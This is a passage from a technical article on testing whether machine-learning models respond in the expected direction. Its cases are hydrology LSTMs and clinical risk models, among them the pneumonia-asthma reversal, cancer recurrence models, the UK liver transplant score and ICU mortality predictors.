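For short warm spells, the best test may be to check whether real rivers respond as the model predicts. In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) proposes extracting response patterns from recorded flows and model predictions with the same statistical method, then comparing them. Kirchner applies this to rainfall, and hydrologists could try it with temperature. If recorded flows do not rise after warm, dry spells in the basins where Bayati and colleagues' LSTM predicts a rise, the network's response would contradict both the data and the experts. If recorded flows do rise, the network has correctly learned a pattern in the data. Hydrologists would still have to find out whether warmth causes the rise or only accompanies it, because only a causal effect would carry over to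 a test that changes temperature alone.

Long-term warming is harder to test because the test requires records in which temperature rises while precipitation and sunlight stay about the same. Wi and Steinschneider trained an LSTM on the coldest years in California river records and tested it on the warmest. It stayed accurate, with an average NSE of 0.79, although it had failed the warming test in six of the 15 basins. Warm years also tend to be sunny, so good predictions for them do not show that the network has separated the effects of temperature and sunlight. Martel and colleagues add that past variation is small compared with the changes expected by the end of the century, so a model that passed such a test could still be wrong about the effects of 6 °C of warming.

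## Hospital risk models: when treatment reverses the expected direction

Doctors give more intensive treatment to patients they consider at high risk, and the treatment often works. Hospital records can therefore link a dangerous condition with a lower death rate. A model that learns this link correctly will fail a sign check based on sound medical knowledge.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case comes from a large mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule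 that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) notes in slides for a talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

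The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have classed them as safe to send home. The team therefore used only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the coefficient and change it.

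Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one of 46 inputs, and each $f_{ij}$ is a function of one of ten selected pairs of inputs. Doctors can plot and inspect every term. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so readability did not reduce accuracy.

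The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the latter two effects had the same cause as the asthma effect. They proposed deleting such terms or redrawing them so that the condition raises the risk.

In another reversal, the model's predicted risk dropped above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues attributed this to mild overfitting, because the data included very few patients over 95. This is a regularity failure, and a monotone constraint is a reasonable way to remove it. The asthma term is instead a sign error, which more data from the same hospitals would reinforce.

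### Current care and changed care

The following invented counts show how asthma can raise the risk of death at each level of care but lower it overall.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 3 of 100 died (3%) |
| Ordinary ward | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) |
| All patients | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) | 111 of 1,000 died (11.1%) |

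The overall rate is lower with asthma because 90% of those patients receive intensive care, compared with 10% of the others.

A model that helps decide on admission cannot use the level of care as an input, because nobody has chosen it yet. If asthma is its only input, its best predictions are 6.5% with asthma and 11.1% without. A sign check that adds asthma to each record would find a violation every time, although both predictions are correct. The check can hold only the model's other inputs fixed, and care is not one of them.

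These predictions describe what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they do now. Someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen under different care. In the notation used earlier for prices, the model estimates *P*(death | asthma), but the decision depends on *P*(death | asthma, do(ward)). If the differences in the table are due to care, the risk on an ordinary ward is 20% with asthma and 12% without. A hospital that trusted the low prediction and sent all 1,000 asthma patients to the ward would have about 200 deaths instead of 65.

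Suppose patients with and without asthma are otherwise alike, and a patient without asthma develops it. If doctors respond as usual, that patient's risk falls from 11.1% to 6.5%, because patients with asthma get better care. The risk rises if care stays the same. The expectation that asthma raises risk is therefore true only at a fixed level of care, and an analyst should state that assumption.

These effects are rarely so easy to separate in real records. Doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so death rates there can be higher than on the wards even when intensive care saves lives. The few asthma patients on ordinary wards may also have been mild cases, in which case 20% would be an underestimate for the rest. A randomised trial could settle the question, but it would withhold intensive care from people who probably need it.

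### When the reversal matters

Caruana (2022) explains in a later talk that the uncorrected pneumonia model is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and its forecast does not change that care. The forecast could still fail at a hospital that treats asthma patients on ordinary wards.

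Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Deleting the asthma term in the example would give everyone the average risk of 8.8%. The model would pass a weak sign check, but its prediction for an asthma patient on an ordinary ward would still be less than half the true risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, makes this deletion and calls it conservative, since asthma patients might have a higher risk than average. Redrawing the term to raise their predicted risk would require a number that the records do not contain.

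*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also discusses adding an input highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model, after which asthma itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This can work only to the extent that the new input captures the difference in care. In the invented example, adding the level of care would let the model recover all four death rates, and a doctor could then compare the predictions for the ward and for intensive care.

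*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) raises a more basic objection. The original model predicted deaths among hospitalised patients, but its users wanted to know whom they could safely send home. The paper criticises Caruana and colleagues for patching the terms that looked wrong instead of pointing out this mismatch. The objection is strong because treatment can distort a risk without reversing it. If a condition would triple the risk of death at home, but hospital care reduces the increase to 10%, the model's response has the right sign but is far too small for deciding whom to send home.

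### Bladder and prostate cancer

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) measured a similar reversal in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. They trained XGBoost on data from 435 bladder cancer patients in a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return. It returned in 153 of them. They then changed each of seven inputs to the next-worse value found in the data and counted how often the predicted risk fell.

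| Input made worse | Share of tests where risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive cancer) | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of past recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

For stage, the model had learned a pattern that was in the records. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the mildest stage, 28.4% at the next stage and 18.8% of those whose recorded stage was carcinoma in situ. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with more advanced disease received more aggressive treatment. They could not test this because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent enough of severity.

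The expectation may also be out of date, because it comes partly from risk tables based on patients treated before long courses of BCG, an immunotherapy, became common. In later research that Abbas and colleagues cite, stage and grade predicted progression and death in patients on such courses, while the number of tumours and past recurrences predicted whether the cancer would return.

In the records, recurrence did rise with the number of tumours, so Abbas and colleagues conclude that the model's reversals on this input cannot be a correctly learned pattern. Noise is a likely cause, because by their own calculation a model with 18 inputs needs 1,454 patients, over three times as many as they had. Their test also counts any fall in predicted risk as a reversal, however small.

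Monotone constraints removed all the violations by leaving stage, grade and carcinoma in situ with almost no influence on the prediction. Accuracy did not fall (the AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them). Abbas and colleagues argue that ignoring stage is safer than reversing its effect, especially in a clinic that assigns treatment differently. That is reasonable, but the unconstrained inputs made up for the lost information and may carry some of the same reversed pattern, which a test that changes only the stage would not detect.

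Treatment is a less convincing explanation for some other reversals. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 American prostate cancer patients. Predicted survival should never rise as the stage gets worse, but it did in both a neural network and an XGBoost model, and the two models' curves looked very different. A strong effect of treatment should appear in any model that fits the data well, as the asthma pattern did in the rules, the logistic regression and the GA²M. The difference between the curves suggests that the data do not determine how survival changes with stage. Stages other than the second were also rare, so both models had few examples of them to learn from.

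Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about the directions they expected, then constrained XGBoost to follow them without compromising its performance. They also showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models reached their predictions for individual patients. The clinicians noticed the difference more when the two models differed greatly on a patient.

In the heart disease trial by Wu and colleagues, increasing ST depression lowered the predicted risk in 77–87% of tests, depending on the model. If the outcome labels were swapped, correcting them would reduce these rates to roughly 13–23% at most. But the logistic regression, which had a perfect score on age, could then fail that test because its positive age coefficient would turn negative.

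### A score that ranks patients for a liver

Since 2018, the UK has ranked patients for each donated liver by their Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the patient's predicted survival with that liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant (AI Snake Oil, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the system could predict longer survival after a patient developed cancer.

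Suppose a model predicts that a patient will survive 4.5 years with a liver transplant and 2 years without one, a benefit of 2.5 years. If a sign error causes the model to raise its prediction without a transplant to 3 years when the patient has cancer, and its prediction with a transplant stays the same, the benefit falls to 1.5 years and the patient moves down the waiting list.

The score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, and no constraint keeps their predictions in the expected order. *Responsiveness Verification* tested the formula for survival without a transplant on 1,000 simulated patients, using the three earlier assumptions about what else changes with cancer. It found significant violations under at least one assumption for 99.9% of the youngest group, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of the oldest group.

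### Generated patients in critical condition

A model can also fail by barely responding to a dangerous change. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested for this in models that predict deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care readings.

The researchers started with real patients who had healthy readings and survived. From five of these, they generated new cases by setting one or more vital signs to values across the range seen in the data and by varying scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. For 12 further cases, they changed a healthy patient's readings step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error, which produced patients who gradually got worse. Doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases. For the others, the researchers relied on published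 normal ranges and labelled patients with persistently critical readings as deaths.

The table shows how many of the critical cases three of the models detected. The channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

| Model | One vital sign critical | Several vital signs critical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

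The models also missed 56% of the gradually deteriorating cases on average. The study's main result is that they failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in its tests. The researchers also tested transformers and models built from decision trees, which also missed some kinds of cases.

A case counts as detected if the predicted risk exceeds the threshold for an alert, so this is a test of size as well as direction. The misses include three kinds of response:

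- **Flat.** The channel-wise LSTM hardly reacted to abnormal glucose or oxygen levels.
- **Right direction, but too small.** Very rapid breathing raised the same model's predicted risk to only about 5%, well below its alert threshold of 22%.
- **Wrong direction.** When six vital signs were all dangerously high, logistic regression predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 58% to a patient with a weak motor response and 1% to an otherwise identical patient with none.

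A monotone constraint addresses only the wrong-way responses, and may merely turn them into flat ones. An alarm system would still miss those patients.

Some of the misses may not be errors. Only about 13% of the real patients in the main dataset died, and staff treat abnormal readings, so a low predicted risk can be right under current care, as with asthma. This explanation is weaker for readings that stay critical for 48 hours, because they suggest that treatment is not working. Most of the cases are variations on the same five patients, and some combinations are unusual, such as a patient who speaks normally but cannot move. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often the models would miss real emergencies.

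The study's breast cancer model shows a reversal with no apparent support in the data. For patients who had died within five years, raising the tumour grade from 3 to 4 reduced the share of alerts from 65.8% to 63.9%. In the records, death was slightly more common at grade 4 (21%) than at grade 3 (19%). Pias and colleagues suggest that the model had too few grade 4 examples, with 3,002 patients compared with 81,749 at grade 3.

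They tried giving deaths more weight in training and adding artificial examples of deaths, but neither helped much, and both sometimes made the response worse. They propose three other remedies, which they did not test:

1. Simple medical rules could catch obvious emergencies before the model makes a prediction. Writing such rules for readings that change over time would take a lot of work.
2. A program could flag patients who are unlike those in the training data. If it were too strict, staff would have too many cases to review.
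3. A language model with medical knowledge could screen patients first, once researchers had established how far to trust it.

### Vital signs with two dangerous extremes

For many vital signs, it is wrong to expect risk to only rise or only fall as the reading increases. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, risk was low at body temperatures from 36 to 40 °C, somewhat higher from 32 to 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. A test that required risk to rise with temperature would count the correct fall in risk between 33 and 36 °C as a violation.

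The logistic regression that Pias and colleagues tested never predicted higher risk at both the low and high ends of a vital sign's range. More flexible models can learn this U-shaped relationship, but the LSTM and the transformer did so only for systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading.

An analyst can split the expectation at the lower and upper limits of a safe range, *L* and *U*:

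$$f(a) \ge f(b) \ \text{ if } a < b \le L, \qquad f(a) \le f(b) \ \text{ if } U \le a < b.$$

As a reading increases, the predicted risk should not rise while the reading is below the lower limit *L* or fall while it is above the upper limit *U*. The analyst expects no particular direction between the limits. Wu and colleagues propose a similar test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which a temperature below 36 °C or above 38.3 °C should raise the predicted risk.

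The limits need to be chosen carefully. In another model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, risk was lowest at a blood pH of around 7.6, although the normal range is about 7.35 to 7.45. An analyst who set *U* at 7.45 would find violations between 7.45 and 7.6. A wider gap between the limits avoids disputes about the exact turning point but leaves more of the curve untested.

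The way data are coded can also hide the shape of a relationship. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. A test that raised this value from 0 to 20 would change a normal reading to a critical one, though it would look like a slight increase in a very slow heart rate.

To build the U-shaped relationship between temperature and risk into a model, a developer can replace temperature *T* with two inputs: max(0, *L* − *T*), which measures how far it is below a lower limit *L*, and max(0, *T* − *U*), which measures how far it is above an upper limit *U*. The developer then requires that the predicted risk never fall as either input increases. An ordinary monotone constraint on temperature would prevent the model from predicting the higher risk at one end of the range.
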